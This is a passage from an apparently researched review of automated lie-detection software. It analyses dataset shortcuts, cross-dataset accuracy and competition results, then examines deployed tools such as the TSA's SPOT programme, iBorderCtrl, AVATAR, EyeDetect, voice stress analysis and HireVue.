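Software can also learn to recognise people. One person appears in 21 of Camara and colleagues' 110 courtroom clips, so a system that associates that face with its more common label can classify most of those clips correctly just by recognising the person. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by training a second network to identify the speaker and altering the features to make that identification harder. They report that this step is especially important for Real-life Trial. It addresses only the speaker's identity, so the software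 could still learn from differences in cameras, rooms and questions.

A better-designed collection can remove some of these differences before training begins. Every speaker in MU3D tells two truths and two lies, so software can't predict the label by recognising the face. The 80 speakers are divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Researchers can't arrange a courtroom collection this way, because they can't ask a defendant to give both an honest and a dishonest answer to the same charge.

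## How lie-detection software performs on new people and settings

Researchers test lie-detection software in two main ways. In a within-dataset test, they train it on part of a collection of recordings and test it on the rest. In a cross-dataset test, they train it on some collections and test it on another, with different people, questions, rooms and microphones. Police use would resemble a cross-dataset test, because the suspects would not appear in any of the training recordings.

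Huang and colleagues report that DecepGPT, the system that writes a report on each clip, classified 87.82% of the courtroom clips in Real-life Trial correctly in a test of the first kind. When they trained it on two collections and tested it on a third, its accuracy averaged 60.11%. The cross-dataset tests left out the courtroom clips, so the change of collection doesn't explain the whole drop. The table gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same three collections throughout. It also includes two earlier systems, LieNet and PECL.

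| System and training data | Accuracy on DOLOS (%) | Accuracy on Bag-of-Lies (%) | Accuracy on MU3D (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecepGPT, trained on the same collection | 73.23 | 63.46 | 61.25 | 65.98 |
| DecepGPT, trained on the other two | 63.46 | 59.62 | 57.24 | 60.11 |
| DecepGPT without its two new modules, trained on the other two | 54.12 | 50.50 | 51.20 | 51.94 |
| PECL, trained on the other two | 54.51 | 51.25 | 55.38 | 53.71 |
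| LieNet, trained on the other two | 54.40 | 54.69 | 51.08 | 53.39 |

In this comparison, DecepGPT scored about six percentage points lower when tested on a new collection. It still did clearly better than the older systems, which scored close to chance. On DOLOS, where 54% of the clips are lies, the older systems did about as well as a program that calls every clip a lie.

Most of DecepGPT's advantage came from one of its two added modules, which combines a pattern learned from all the recordings with an adjustment for each new recording. That module alone raised the average from 51.94% to 58.04%. The other module trains the system to make its predictions from the picture alone and from the sound alone agree with its combined prediction, which makes it less likely to rely on only the picture or only the sound.

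Guo and colleagues found a sharper drop with simpler software. A network that classified courtroom clips from a picture of their sound was right 75.78% of the time within that collection. The same kind of network, trained on the courtroom clips, was almost no use on other collections, scoring 46.77% on Bag-of-Lies, 52.19% on MU3D and 53.47% on Box of Lies.

Lin, Mai and colleagues (2025) give one reason in *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection*. They plotted the features that software extracts from six collections, with similar clips close together. The sound features formed an almost completely separate cluster for each collection. Face images overlapped a little more, and measurements of action units, gaze and emotion overlapped most. A rule learned from the sound in one collection may therefore not work on another. This fits the cross-dataset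 tests by Guo and colleagues, in which the combination of action units, gaze and emotion was the best single type of input, although it averaged only 55.41%.

### Recognising the speaker

A within-dataset score can be high because the software was trained on other clips of the people it is tested on. Suppose a collection contains two clips each of 50 people, and everyone either lies in both clips or tells the truth in both. A researcher picks 20 of the 100 clips at random for testing and trains the software on the other 80. For about 81% of the test clips, the same person's other clip will be in the training set. A program that only recognises faces can label those clips correctly, and it will be right about half the time on the rest. Its accuracy will be about 90%, although it has learned nothing about lying. If the researcher instead keeps each person's two clips together, in either the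 training set or the test set, the program's accuracy will fall to 50%.

Real-life Trial is vulnerable to this problem. It has 121 clips of 56 people, and because most labels depend on the verdict, many speakers appear only as liars or only as truth tellers. Huang and colleagues do not report whether any speaker's courtroom clips appeared in both the training and test data, so some of the 87.82% may come from recognizing speakers rather than detecting lies.

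DecepGPT's video sampling adds to the suspicion. The system uses eight frames from each recording, and the courtroom clips average 28 seconds, so their frames are three or four seconds apart. These stills clearly show who is speaking and in what room, but little of how the person moves. The system also receives the sound, which could contain real cues to deception as well as the speaker's identity.

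Recognising people doesn't help a model detect lies in MU3D, because everyone in it tells two truths and two lies. DecepGPT's within-dataset accuracy on MU3D was 61.25%, and Guo and colleagues' best result was 57.59%. The contrast with the courtroom clips might instead be due to the stakes, if high stakes produce clearer cues, since people in MU3D had little to lose. Testing models on courtroom speakers who were not in the training data would help to settle this, because real cues to high-stakes lies should still work on new speakers.

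### Recognising the speaker's sex

Software can still use shortcuts when no speaker appears in both the training and test data. Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022) found in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection* that the speaker's sex predicted the label in the courtroom data. By the counts in the previous section, calling every woman a liar and every man truthful would be right for about 70% of the clips.

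The rule based on sex is hard for software to beat. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, LieNet scored 67.33% on the courtroom clips and PECL scored 71.00%, so neither did much better or worse than that rule. Researchers did not all keep the same clips, so small differences mean little. DecepGPT scored 87.82% and another system, AFFAKT, scored 86.70%. Sex alone can't explain scores that high, but software can combine a person's sex with other information that is irrelevant to lying.

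Researchers can check for this shortcut by reporting results for men and women separately, or by testing on equal numbers of lies and truths from each sex, so that the rule based on sex would be right only half the time.

Software that learned to treat a high voice as a sign of lying would score higher on the courtroom collection because of this imbalance. At a border crossing, the same bias would lead to more false accusations against women.

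### Missing clips, uneven labels and small tests

Researchers often remove recordings that the software can't process properly. Guo and colleagues dropped 13 of the 121 courtroom clips and reduced Box of Lies, which has 1,049 labelled passages, to 101 clips. They had good reason, since many of the Box of Lies clips showed one person while another was speaking, but a system in use would have to deal with such recordings or give no answer. The network that scored 75.78% on the remaining 108 courtroom clips classified about 82 correctly, which is 68% of the original 121.

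Huang and colleagues were even more selective in choosing clips for T4-Deception, their collection from four countries' game shows. Each clip had to show the speaker's upper body, with nobody else in the picture and no other voice audible. These rules make it easier to tell which behaviour belongs to whom, but they would exclude footage of an airport queue or of an interview in which the officer interrupts.

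The meaning of an accuracy score also depends on the mix of lies and truths. T4-Deception contains two lies for every truth in each country. If the test clips had the same mix, a program that labeled every clip a lie would be right 66.7% of the time. DecepGPT averaged 62.58% when Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same country, and 57.69% when they tested it on a different one. They present this modest difference as evidence that the system works across cultures, but it could equally be small because accuracy was already low. The Vietnamese and Bulgarian parts of the collection are also very small.

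With so few clips, a small improvement may mean nothing. Lin, Mai and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy on Box of Lies from 57.43% to 58.42% after training on Bag-of-Lies. On the cleaned set of 101 clips, that is 59 correct answers instead of 58. Their larger improvement, from 55.45% to 63.37% after training on courtroom clips, is eight more correct answers. A program that guessed on 101 clips would often score between 40% and 60%.

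### Between laboratory and courtroom

Defenders of behavioural lie detection, such as Matsumoto and Wilson, argue that trivial lies in a laboratory reveal little about serious ones. Researchers can use software to test whether the two kinds of lie share any cues. If serious lies produce the same behaviour as trivial ones, only more strongly, software trained on laboratory lies should do especially well on courtroom clips.

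Guo and colleagues tested seven combinations of input and network in both directions. The table shows the average and range of their scores.

| Training data | Test data | Average accuracy (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-Lies (laboratory) | Courtroom | 52.2 | 46.7–58.9 |
| MU3D (laboratory) | Courtroom | 56.6 | 46.7–66.4 |
| Courtroom | Bag-of-Lies (laboratory) | 51.3 | 46.8–54.5 |
| Courtroom | MU3D (laboratory) | 52.7 | 50.3–56.9 |

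The averages are close to chance, except for MU3D's, which is modestly higher. The highest score, 66.4%, came from software that used only emotions estimated from the face. The same method scored 50.5% on the courtroom clips when trained on Bag-of-Lies.

After training on both laboratory collections, a network that processed the raw sound of the voice classified 69.16% of the courtroom clips correctly. Guo and colleagues also tried two other ways of ordering the training clips, and this network scored 64.49% and 67.29%. The other six combinations scored between 44% and 60%. Three good results are stronger evidence than one, though all three used the same courtroom clips.

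The network may have learned a vocal cue common to laboratory and courtroom lies. Or it may have classified higher voices as deceptive and scored higher because of the imbalance between men and women. Separate results for each sex would help to tell which explanation is right. A similar network trained on the courtroom clips did no better than chance, scoring 51.08% on Bag-of-Lies and 50.94% on MU3D.

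These results are consistent with serious and trivial lies looking different. But differences in cameras, rooms and labels could produce the same failure even if the lies were alike. Either way, a good laboratory score is little reason to expect the software to work on suspects.

When Guo and colleagues combined several inputs, their best average in cross-dataset tests was 58.58% after training on one collection and 59.13% after training on several. A training method designed to find patterns common to all the collections raised the average to 59.69%. Together, the added data and refined method improved the average by only about one percentage point.

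### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Competitions should be a better guide to what software can do, because many teams face the same test and the organisers check their work. Two have focused on cross-dataset lie detection. The first, in 2025, attracted 21 teams, and the second, in 2026, 18. The organisers ranked the teams by accuracy and published their F1 scores too.

| Year and place | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
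|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 62.44 | 43.89 |
| 2025, second | 60.43 | 56.99 |
| 2025, third | 58.93 | 45.33 |
| 2026, first | 71.35 | 63.90 |
| 2026, second | 57.62 | 7.69 |
| 2026, third | 57.22 | 11.31 |

F1 measures how well a program finds one of the two kinds of clip, called the positive class. It combines precision, the share of clips labelled positive that really are positive, with recall, the share of positive clips that the program finds. The formula is

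F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of positive clips labelled correctly, FP the number of negative clips labelled positive, and FN the number of positive clips missed. Correctly labelled negative clips do not appear in the formula, so a program can't get a high F1 by calling everything negative.

The competition rules define lies as the positive class but code lies as 0 and truths as 1. Scoring programs commonly treat 1 as positive, so it is unclear whether the published F1 scores measure how well lies or truths were detected.

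#### What the 2025 teams were tested on

The 2025 competition had two stages. In the first, according to the organisers, Lin and colleagues, teams trained their software on Real-life Trial, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D and tested it on Box of Lies. The published ranking comes from the second stage. The runners-up, Lin, Mai and colleagues, report that the clips for this stage came from the test portions of DOLOS and MDPE, a collection that also records personality and emotion. The runners-up also used both collections to train their software.

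The final ranking used new clips, but software could learn about the studio, the show's format and the recording equipment from the training portions. The ranking was therefore not a strict test of whether software works on an entirely new collection.

The runners-up also used the test recordings during training, without their labels. Their method adjusts the software until features from the training clips and the test clips look alike. This is a recognised technique, and it could work in practice if an agency first gathered a batch of its own recordings, but it would not help with the first person interviewed in a new setting.

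Their choice of settings may also have inflated the result. They compared 11 settings of the method on the final test clips, with scores from 54.91% to 60.43%, and the ranking uses the highest. Some of the best setting's advantage is probably luck that would not recur on new clips.

All three leading scores are consistent with a test set of 599 clips. The winner classified 374 of them correctly, 12 more than the runner-up. The two programs differed more in which kinds of clips they got right. Based on the F1 scores, the winner correctly labelled 88 positive clips and 286 negative ones, while the runner-up correctly labelled 157 positive and 205 negative. An agency choosing between them would need to know whether "positive" meant lying or truthful, because one program would catch more liars and the other would clear more honest people.

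#### The 2026 result

In 2026 the organisers added Box of Lies to the training data and used 382 DOLOS clips for the first stage. The ranking again comes from the second stage, but neither Zhu and colleagues nor the competition's website, *The 2nd Workshop & Challenge on Subtle Visual Computing (SVC)*, identifies the data used in that stage. The data can't have been the same 382 clips, because 71.35% of 382 is not a whole number.

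The second-placed team's accuracy of 57.62% looks respectable beside the cross-dataset results above, but its F1 of 7.69% suggests that its software gave nearly the same answer every time. Suppose that a test has 1,000 clips, of which 420 are positive. A program calls only 40 clips positive and is right about 18 of them. It also correctly labels 558 of the 580 negative clips, so its accuracy is 57.6%. Its F1 is

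2 × 18 / (2 × 18 + 22 + 402) = 7.8%

These figures almost match the real ones. A program that labeled all 1,000 clips negative would have an F1 of zero and an accuracy of 58%, slightly higher than the accuracy of the program designed to tell them apart.

The mix in this example is invented, but the published scores support the same conclusion. The winner's scores imply that at least 25% of the clips were positive. The runner-up correctly labelled less than 2% of all clips as positive, so it found at most about 7% of the positive clips. The third-placed team found at most about 11%. These two programs therefore labelled almost everyone truthful or almost everyone deceptive, depending on which class was positive.

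The winning team's scores imply that it correctly labelled at least 57% of the positive clips and at least 61% of the negative ones, and that the two rates averaged about 70% or more. A program that always gives the same answer would average 50%, and the people in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis averaged 54%. The estimates for the winner depend on at most about 44% of the clips being positive, which follows because the second-placed team's correctly labelled negative clips made up about 56% of the total. The rules required the organisers to reproduce each result independently from the team's code.

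This team turned facial measurements into sentences and had a language model interpret them. The result is a good reason to pursue that idea, but we can't tell from the overall score how much the language model contributed, because the system also used other inputs.

The test data are unnamed, so it is unclear how far the winner's 71.35% accuracy would carry over to new people and settings. If the final clips came from a collection that the teams had also trained on, as in 2025, the result is best compared with within-dataset scores, such as DecepGPT's 73.23% on DOLOS. If they came from a completely new collection, it is the strongest cross-dataset result described here, more than ten percentage points above DecepGPT's average. Testing the same software, unchanged, on another collection would show how well its accuracy carries over.

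### General AI models as judges

A general AI model can judge a recording without being trained on labelled lies. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, tested general models instructed to answer as if they were particular people. In one of their studies, the models correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths.

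With equal numbers of lies and truths, overall accuracy was 52.7%. The personas called about 83% of all statements lies, whereas people tend to judge statements true. Their d, a signal detection measure that separates ability from bias, was about 0.21, compared with 0.24 for people, so they were about as good as people at telling lies from truths.

Huang and colleagues compared DecepGPT with several general models. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the video without sound and asked it to list cues, explain its reasoning and reach a verdict. It correctly judged 66.38% of the clips in DOLOS, 57.14% in Bag-of-Lies and 54.12% in MU3D, an average of 59.21%. DecepGPT averaged 60.11% after training on other collections, and GPT-4o scored higher than it on DOLOS. Training on hundreds of labelled lies seems to have given DecepGPT little advantage over GPT-4o on recordings from a new source.

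GPT-4o's score on DOLOS should be treated with some caution because the clips come from a television show that is available online. Its training data may include discussions of particular episodes, so it might have benefited from information about a player or a story that has nothing to do with behaviour in the clip. This risk is lower for the laboratory collections, and GPT-4o did worse on them.

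Other general models did worse. Qwen-Omni, from the Chinese company Alibaba, received both picture and sound and averaged 49.07%. Huang and colleagues also trained three models with publicly available weights (VideoLLaMA2, SALMONN2 and Qwen2.5-7B-VL) on the same collections they were tested on. These scored between 44% and 54%. Evidently, a model that can describe a video fluently cannot always judge whether the speaker is lying.

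Much more capable general models have appeared since these tests, so the scores don't show the limit of what such models can do. A better model may follow a story more closely and notice when it is implausible or short of detail. That would help, because words carry more information about lying than faces do. But a better model can't detect a facial cue that isn't in the recording. Tests of newer models will need private recordings, because the models may have been trained on anything already on the internet.

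### What reviews of the research have found

Results vary widely across the field. *Deception detection with machine learning* (Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2023) systematically reviewed studies that used many kinds of data, including text. Reported performance ranged from 51% to 100%, and 19 studies reported accuracy above 90%.

Accuracy figures from different studies can't be ranked directly because the tests differ. A study may report 95% using a few dozen clips, with the same speakers in training and testing. A 60% result on a collection not used in training could easily be a better guide to how software would perform on a stranger.

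Constâncio and colleagues also conclude that labelled recordings from real life are scarce. This limits validation as much as training. To find out whether software works on burglary suspects or visa applicants, researchers need recordings of such people and independent evidence of which ones were lying. Recordings from more game shows would enlarge the training collections but provide neither.

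## Lie-detection tools at borders, in policing and in hiring

Agencies and companies tried lie-detection tools on travellers, suspects and job applicants without independent tests showing that they worked. The tools' developers produced most of the accuracy figures, usually in experiments with volunteers.

### SPOT, the airport checklist

The US airport programme that Vrij and Fisher describe, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), relied on human observers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing it in 2003 and introduced it widely in 2007. By 2012, about 3,000 behaviour detection officers were working at 176 airports.

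Officers worked in pairs, watching the queue and adding up points for behaviour and appearance that supposedly indicated stress, fear or deception. TSA trained them to recognise 94 such signs and said they needed less than 30 seconds to assess an average passenger. If a passenger scored enough points, the officers searched them and any bags, checked their travel documents and made casual conversation, which took about 13 minutes. They called the police if the passenger scored more points or they found something such as a forged document.

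The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed SPOT several times. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reports that the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007 and concludes that the available evidence did not support using behaviour to identify dangerous passengers. GAO relied partly on the meta-analyses described earlier and also examined a validation study that a contractor completed in 2011 for the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department.

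In one part of that study, officers at 43 airports screened 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT and 71,589 who were meant to be selected at random. SPOT found more "high-risk" passengers, meaning people who had forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or whom the police arrested. This direct comparison is the right kind of test, but the officers knew how each passenger had been selected, so they may have searched the SPOT group more thoroughly. The comparison group also wasn't always chosen at random. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. Some airports excluded types of passenger whom local officials thought it unreasonable to search.

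Even a well-run comparison could not have shown that body language explained any difference between the groups, because officers could also see passengers' physical appearance. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, in which security staff were more likely to question passengers selected for their behaviour than passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers chose a comparison group with physical characteristics similar to the first group's. They attributed the original difference more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

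The other part of the validation study examined 41 indicators in the records of about 248,000 referrals. The contractor reported that 14 were more common among passengers who turned out to be high-risk. GAO analysed all the data and found 18 such indicators, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. An indicator could be in both groups because the study used several definitions of high risk. GAO considered the records too unreliable to support either conclusion, partly because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger.

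The 20 negative results don't prove that those behaviours are signs of innocence. The records cover only passengers whom officers had already referred, so a passenger who reached the threshold without showing one of these behaviours must usually have shown others. If those others were better signs of wrongdoing, the first behaviour would seem to indicate innocence even if it was unrelated to innocence.

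At 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, officers in TSA's SPOT programme referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. This amounted to one arrest for every 167 referrals, or roughly 36 hours of extra screening per arrest. The recorded reasons included forged documents, suspected drugs, outstanding warrants, immigration offences and undeclared currency. TSA could not say whether any referral had uncovered a link to terrorism, because other agencies rarely told it how their investigations ended. Terrorists are so rare among passengers that SPOT could be able to detect them and still lead to no terrorism arrests, and arrests for drugs don't show whether it has that ability.

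Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It objected that the published research did not concern airports and said that unpublished research supported the programme. TSA said that behaviour detection was an accepted practice in law enforcement and that its officers also talked to passengers. GAO replied that officers had these conversations only after selecting someone for screening. Its review had also included studies of serious lies, such as those told in police interviews.

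The department was right that judging short video clips differs from watching an airport queue. That is a good reason to test the method at airports, but the department's own airport test was too flawed to show whether the method works. The department also argued that SPOT tried to detect fear and stress rather than lies, although TSA wrote in its strategic plan that the purpose was to find people who intended harm. Officers looking for fear would also select people who were afraid of flying, of missing a flight or of the officers themselves.

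TSA later reduced its 94 signs to 36, mostly by combining them, and gave GAO 178 sources in support of the new list. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), 137 of these were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police or industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 contained valid evidence for the signs TSA cited them to support. They supported eight of the 36 signs, leaving 28 with no valid evidence.

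The travel blog Wandr.me's *US GAO says TSA BDO program is BS* quotes two examples from GAO's full report. TSA cited 63 sources for treating heavy sweating as a sign of danger. One was sound original research, but it did not support using sweating that way. TSA cited 105 sources for the indicator that someone seemed to be disguising their normal appearance, and none was original research that met accepted standards. In its reply, Homeland Security cited a passenger whom officers had caught hiding drugs, and argued that terrorists might use the same techniques to hide explosives. GAO objected that finding smugglers doesn't show that officers can find terrorists.

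The programme still cost about $186 million in fiscal 2016, when it employed 2,393 officers. In 2017 GAO found that TSA had data on how well its explosives-detection dogs and baggage checks worked, but none for behaviour detection. TSA ended the separate programme and abolished the officers' post early in fiscal 2018, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that screeners trained in the method still used it, mostly alongside dog teams.

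GAO also looked into complaints that officers were selecting passengers by race or ethnicity. Of 25 randomly chosen officers it interviewed for the 2013 review, five said profiling was happening at their airport and 20 said they had not seen it. TSA's records did not include passengers' race, so nobody could use them to check the complaints. In 2019 GAO found that supervisors' checklists still did not include checking for profiling, and Homeland Security agreed to introduce a way to monitor it.

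### Silent Talker and iBorderCtrl

Silent Talker is a patented system developed at Manchester Metropolitan University. It became the lie-detection part of iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million research project funded by the European Union, with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. At home, travellers answered questions from an animated border guard on their computer while a webcam recorded their faces. At the border, an official scanned a code and saw the traveller's honesty score, along with the results of document and identity checks.

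*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018), written by the software's developers, gives the most detailed account of how it works. The software tracks 38 "channels" covering the eyes, the face and the angle of the head. Small networks first find the eyes and other features and classify their state, for example whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed. The system summarises the changes over each second, and another network scores that second from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer is the average of its one-second scores. Averages above 0.05 count as deceptive, those below −0.05 as truthful, and the rest as unknown.

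Critics and journalists have often said that iBorderCtrl looks for microexpressions, but O'Shea and colleagues reject this. Their "microgestures" are much smaller movements, such as one eye going from open to half closed, which the software does not need to interpret as emotions. They accept that no single behaviour is a good sign of lying and rely on the network to find combinations that are. They argue that this protects the system from psychologists' mistakes about particular cues, but like other trained software, it can also learn patterns unrelated to lying.

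To train and test the software, the developers recruited 32 people, 15 to tell the truth and 17 to lie. Everyone packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?" The truth tellers used their own identities. The liars used false identities, and each had a forbidden item hidden in a perfume box. These items included soap powder standing in for drugs and a test tube of supposedly infectious material. The border guard was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a researcher controlled the questions.

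O'Shea and colleagues found that the software classified about 97% of the seconds of interview correctly when its training data included other seconds from the same people's interviews. Accuracy fell to about 75% for people who were not in the training data. They acknowledge that the first figure reflects what the network had learned about those individuals.

The first test was even easier than it sounds because the samples must have overlapped heavily. The team extracted 86,586 one-second samples, which without overlap would amount to 45 minutes of video per person, far longer than anyone needs to answer 13 short questions. If each sample began one frame after the last, neighbouring samples shared 29 of their 30 frames, and most test samples had a near copy in the training data.

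The 75% figure, which the press reported widely, comes from nine rounds of testing. In each round, the team set aside one truth teller and one liar, trained the software on the other 30 people and tested it on those two. Accuracy for individual people ranged from 10% to 100%. If each pair is treated as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 61% to 89%, so the software probably did better than chance in this experiment.

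The software may have used people's sex, rather than signs of lying, to tell liars from truth tellers. Only three of the 15 truth tellers were women, compared with seven of the 17 liars. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) reports that sex was one of the 38 inputs, so the software did not have to infer it from the face. Sorting the published results by sex gives the following averages.

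| People tested | Number of tests | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful men | 8 | 80% |
| Truthful women | 1 | 38% |
| Deceptive men | 4 | 57% |
| Deceptive women | 5 | 87% |

Software that tended to call women liars would produce this pattern. Calling every woman a liar and every man truthful would have given the right answer in 13 of the 18 cases, or 72%, almost as often as the software did. Sex may not fully explain the results, since the software did somewhat better than chance on the men alone, but those 12 tests are too few to establish much. The developers also warned that the imbalance in sex and ethnicity might have affected the results.

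The developers had hoped that more participants would improve accuracy on new people. *Deception in the eyes of deceiver* (Khan, Crockett and colleagues, 2021) is another study of automated lie detection, but it also comes from members of the development team.

*We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (The Intercept, 2019) describes a reporter's test of the system before she crossed from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system judged four of her answers false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. A Hungarian police officer told her the result called for further checks, but nobody carried them out. She learned her score only by making a formal request under European privacy law.

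One person's experience can't establish an error rate, but hers is what you would expect from the developers' own results. If the software misjudges a quarter of honest answers, it will get about four of an average honest traveller's 16 answers wrong.

The pilots could not easily provide a better figure, because officials at a real border seldom know which travellers are lying. The European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020) says the project had finished, detailed results were not yet available and public reports would follow later that year. No independent team appears to have published a test of the software on travellers whose honesty the team could verify.

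#### The court case over the documents

Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for its documents on the project. In January 2019 the agency released some and withheld the rest, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. Breyer then sued the agency.

In December 2021, in the first of two judgments summarised in the law firm Debandt's *Breyer Case*, the EU's General Court partly agreed with Breyer. It found that the agency had not properly examined his request for documents about how the project was authorised, and should have released more about how it was carried out. Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl* says he then received many documents, with considerable redactions.

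Breyer appealed for full access, arguing that the public had paid for the research and needed to be able to check its scientific basis. The EU Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023. It accepted that the public could have a genuine interest in such documents but did not think this automatically outweighed commercial secrecy. However, it criticised part of the lower court's reasoning, saying that the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights did not prove that they had done so, and could not by itself justify refusing access to documents that might show whether they had.

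The case left outside researchers without some of the information they would need to assess the system. It did not decide whether the software works or whether using it would be lawful. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) reports that no lie or emotion detectors were in use at EU borders as of October 2024.

### The AVATAR kiosk

AVATAR, developed at the University of Arizona, also uses a computer-generated interviewer, but at a kiosk. Its sensors record the traveller's voice and eye movements, among other things. O'Shea and colleagues note that such systems tend to measure arousal as a substitute for deception, so they depend on liars being more aroused than honest people. Aaron Elkins, one of the developers, told CNBC in 2018 that the system was right 60% to 75% of the time and occasionally 80%.

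The developers ran a series of experiments. In the last one, participants tried to smuggle a mock bomb past the on-screen interviewer. O'Shea and colleagues, rival developers who use a similar method, take these experiments as evidence that a virtual interviewer can have a recognisable personality and bring out cues to deception. Their opinion is informed, but it is not an independent test.

AVATAR has also had trials outside the laboratory. The team tested an early version with border guards from several EU countries in 2012, and the kiosk was later used at the southern US border to interview applicants for a faster crossing scheme. A trial with real applicants can show whether people understand the questions and whether the sensors work in a busy office, but it can't measure accuracy unless researchers have another way to know who lied.

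Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik wrote in 2019 that little was known about the outcomes of these trials, or of a 2011 trial in which the UK Border Agency used ordinary and thermal images of faces to look for stress, anxiety and deception at an immigration desk. No border agency is publicly known to use AVATAR routinely.

### EyeDetect

EyeDetect, sold by the American company Converus, has had more commercial success. By 2019 its customers included dozens of local US police departments, the government of Afghanistan and McDonald's. A company in Colombia used it to check whether employees were manipulating its database to get loans for relatives, and British police were trying it on convicted sex offenders.

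The test takes about half an hour. The person reads statements on a screen, such as a denial of having used illegal drugs, and marks each one true or false while a camera tracks the eyes. The software measures changes in pupil size, response time, and how the person reads each statement, including how long their eyes rest on it and whether they reread it. It then compares reactions to statements on different topics. The theory is that lying takes more mental effort, which widens the pupils. Converus has advertised an accuracy of about 86%.

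That figure is close to the results of experiments by researchers who helped develop the method, including John Kircher, who also helped develop EyeDetect. In *Lyin' Eyes* (2012), Cook, Kircher and colleagues had some volunteers commit a mock crime, while others only learned about it. All of them then responded to written statements about the crime. Guilty participants' pupils widened more at statements they answered falsely, but they spent less time reading and rereading those statements. An equation that combined the measurements correctly classified 85% of participants.

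The change in pupil size agrees with the 2003 meta-analysis, but pupil dilation alone would give an accuracy of only 58%, so most of EyeDetect's advantage would have to come from the reading measurements and from comparing each person's reactions to different topics. As with the televised appeals, overfitting could also make the equation less accurate on new people.

A mock thief also knows what the test is about. A job applicant who reads a statement about past drug use may think of a brother's addiction or wonder whether one cigarette at university counts. Foucher and Huckauf found that people's pupils widen at things that matter to them, even when they are trying to reveal those things rather than hide them. If one topic worries an honest applicant more than another, comparing the applicant's responses to the two topics won't remove the effect of that worry.

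Converus can't establish the test's accuracy on job applicants by counting how many fail, or how many of those who fail later confess. Applicants who lied and passed have no reason to say so, and neither failing nor refusing to confess proves that an applicant lied.

### Voice stress analysis

Voice stress analysis is older than the other automated tools and, unlike them, has been independently tested in the field. Its proponents claim that lying causes stress or mental effort, that this alters tiny tremors in the voice, and that software can measure the change. The National Academies' 2003 review of lie detection found "little or no scientific basis" for using such software.

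A 2007 study by Damphousse and colleagues tested two programs in an Oklahoma jail. The researchers asked more than 300 recently arrested people whether they had used various illegal drugs in the past few days, then compared the answers with urine tests. This allowed them to identify real and potentially embarrassing lies without having to tell anyone to lie.

On average, the programs identified 15% of the people who lied about recent drug use. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite this result as worse than chance, but that judgment also requires knowing how the programs classified honest people. They correctly classified about 91.5% of honest people and wrongly classified about 8.5% as deceptive. The average of the accuracy rates for liars and honest people is 53%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Damphousse and colleagues concluded that the programs did no better than chance. The main problem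 in practice was that the programs classified nearly everyone as truthful, including 85% of the liars.

Defenders of the technology can object that these people had little to fear because the researchers promised them confidentiality. But higher stakes would put more stress on innocent suspects as well as guilty ones.

The study did find one possible benefit, which is that people may be more honest when they believe a machine can catch them. Only about 14% of the participants, counting both drug users and non-users, lied, compared with about 40% in an earlier project that asked arrested people similar questions without voice software. The groups were not randomly assigned, so something else could explain the difference. If the effect is real, a convincing fake would work just as well until people learned it was fake. Police might also trust the machine's result and stop questioning a liar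 who passed.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried a related product on people claiming benefits. After three years of trials that cost £2.4 million, the department decided that the software was not useful. The Swedish phoneticians Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda had already examined the product's method and found no scientific support for the manufacturer's claims. Companies still sell voice stress software to police.

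### Faces in job interviews

Most companies that analyse recorded job interviews have claimed to measure a candidate's personality or suitability, not honesty. A company can test a suitability score by hiring people without looking at it and later comparing it with how well they do the job. It can test a personality score by checking whether the same person gets similar scores on different days and whether those scores agree with an established questionnaire. Testing a claim to detect lying requires answers independently shown to be true or false, so good results in the other two tests would not support it.

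The American company HireVue became the best-known user of facial analysis in hiring. Its software scored candidates' facial movements, words and voices, and the company claimed that it could predict job performance. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about the system to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis, saying that its analysis of language had improved so much that visual information no longer added significant value. It continued to assess what candidates said.

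In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk independently tested software from the Munich company Retorio that estimated personality traits from short videos. An actress gave the same answers in different outfits, and her scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf. Adding a bookshelf to the background of a video also changed the scores. A few videos can't show how accurate the software was overall, but they show that its scores could change with details, such as glasses or a bookshelf, that don't affect personality. Software that looked for lies in the same recordings could make the same mistake.

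*Deception Detection in Online Automated Job Interviews* (Twyman, Pentland and Spitzley, 2018) describes a system that asks every candidate the same questions and extracts signs of deception from video of the answers. The researchers tested a prototype in a simulated job interview and reported that the idea had potential. They described this as research in progress, so it is not evidence that an employer could use the system to reject people.

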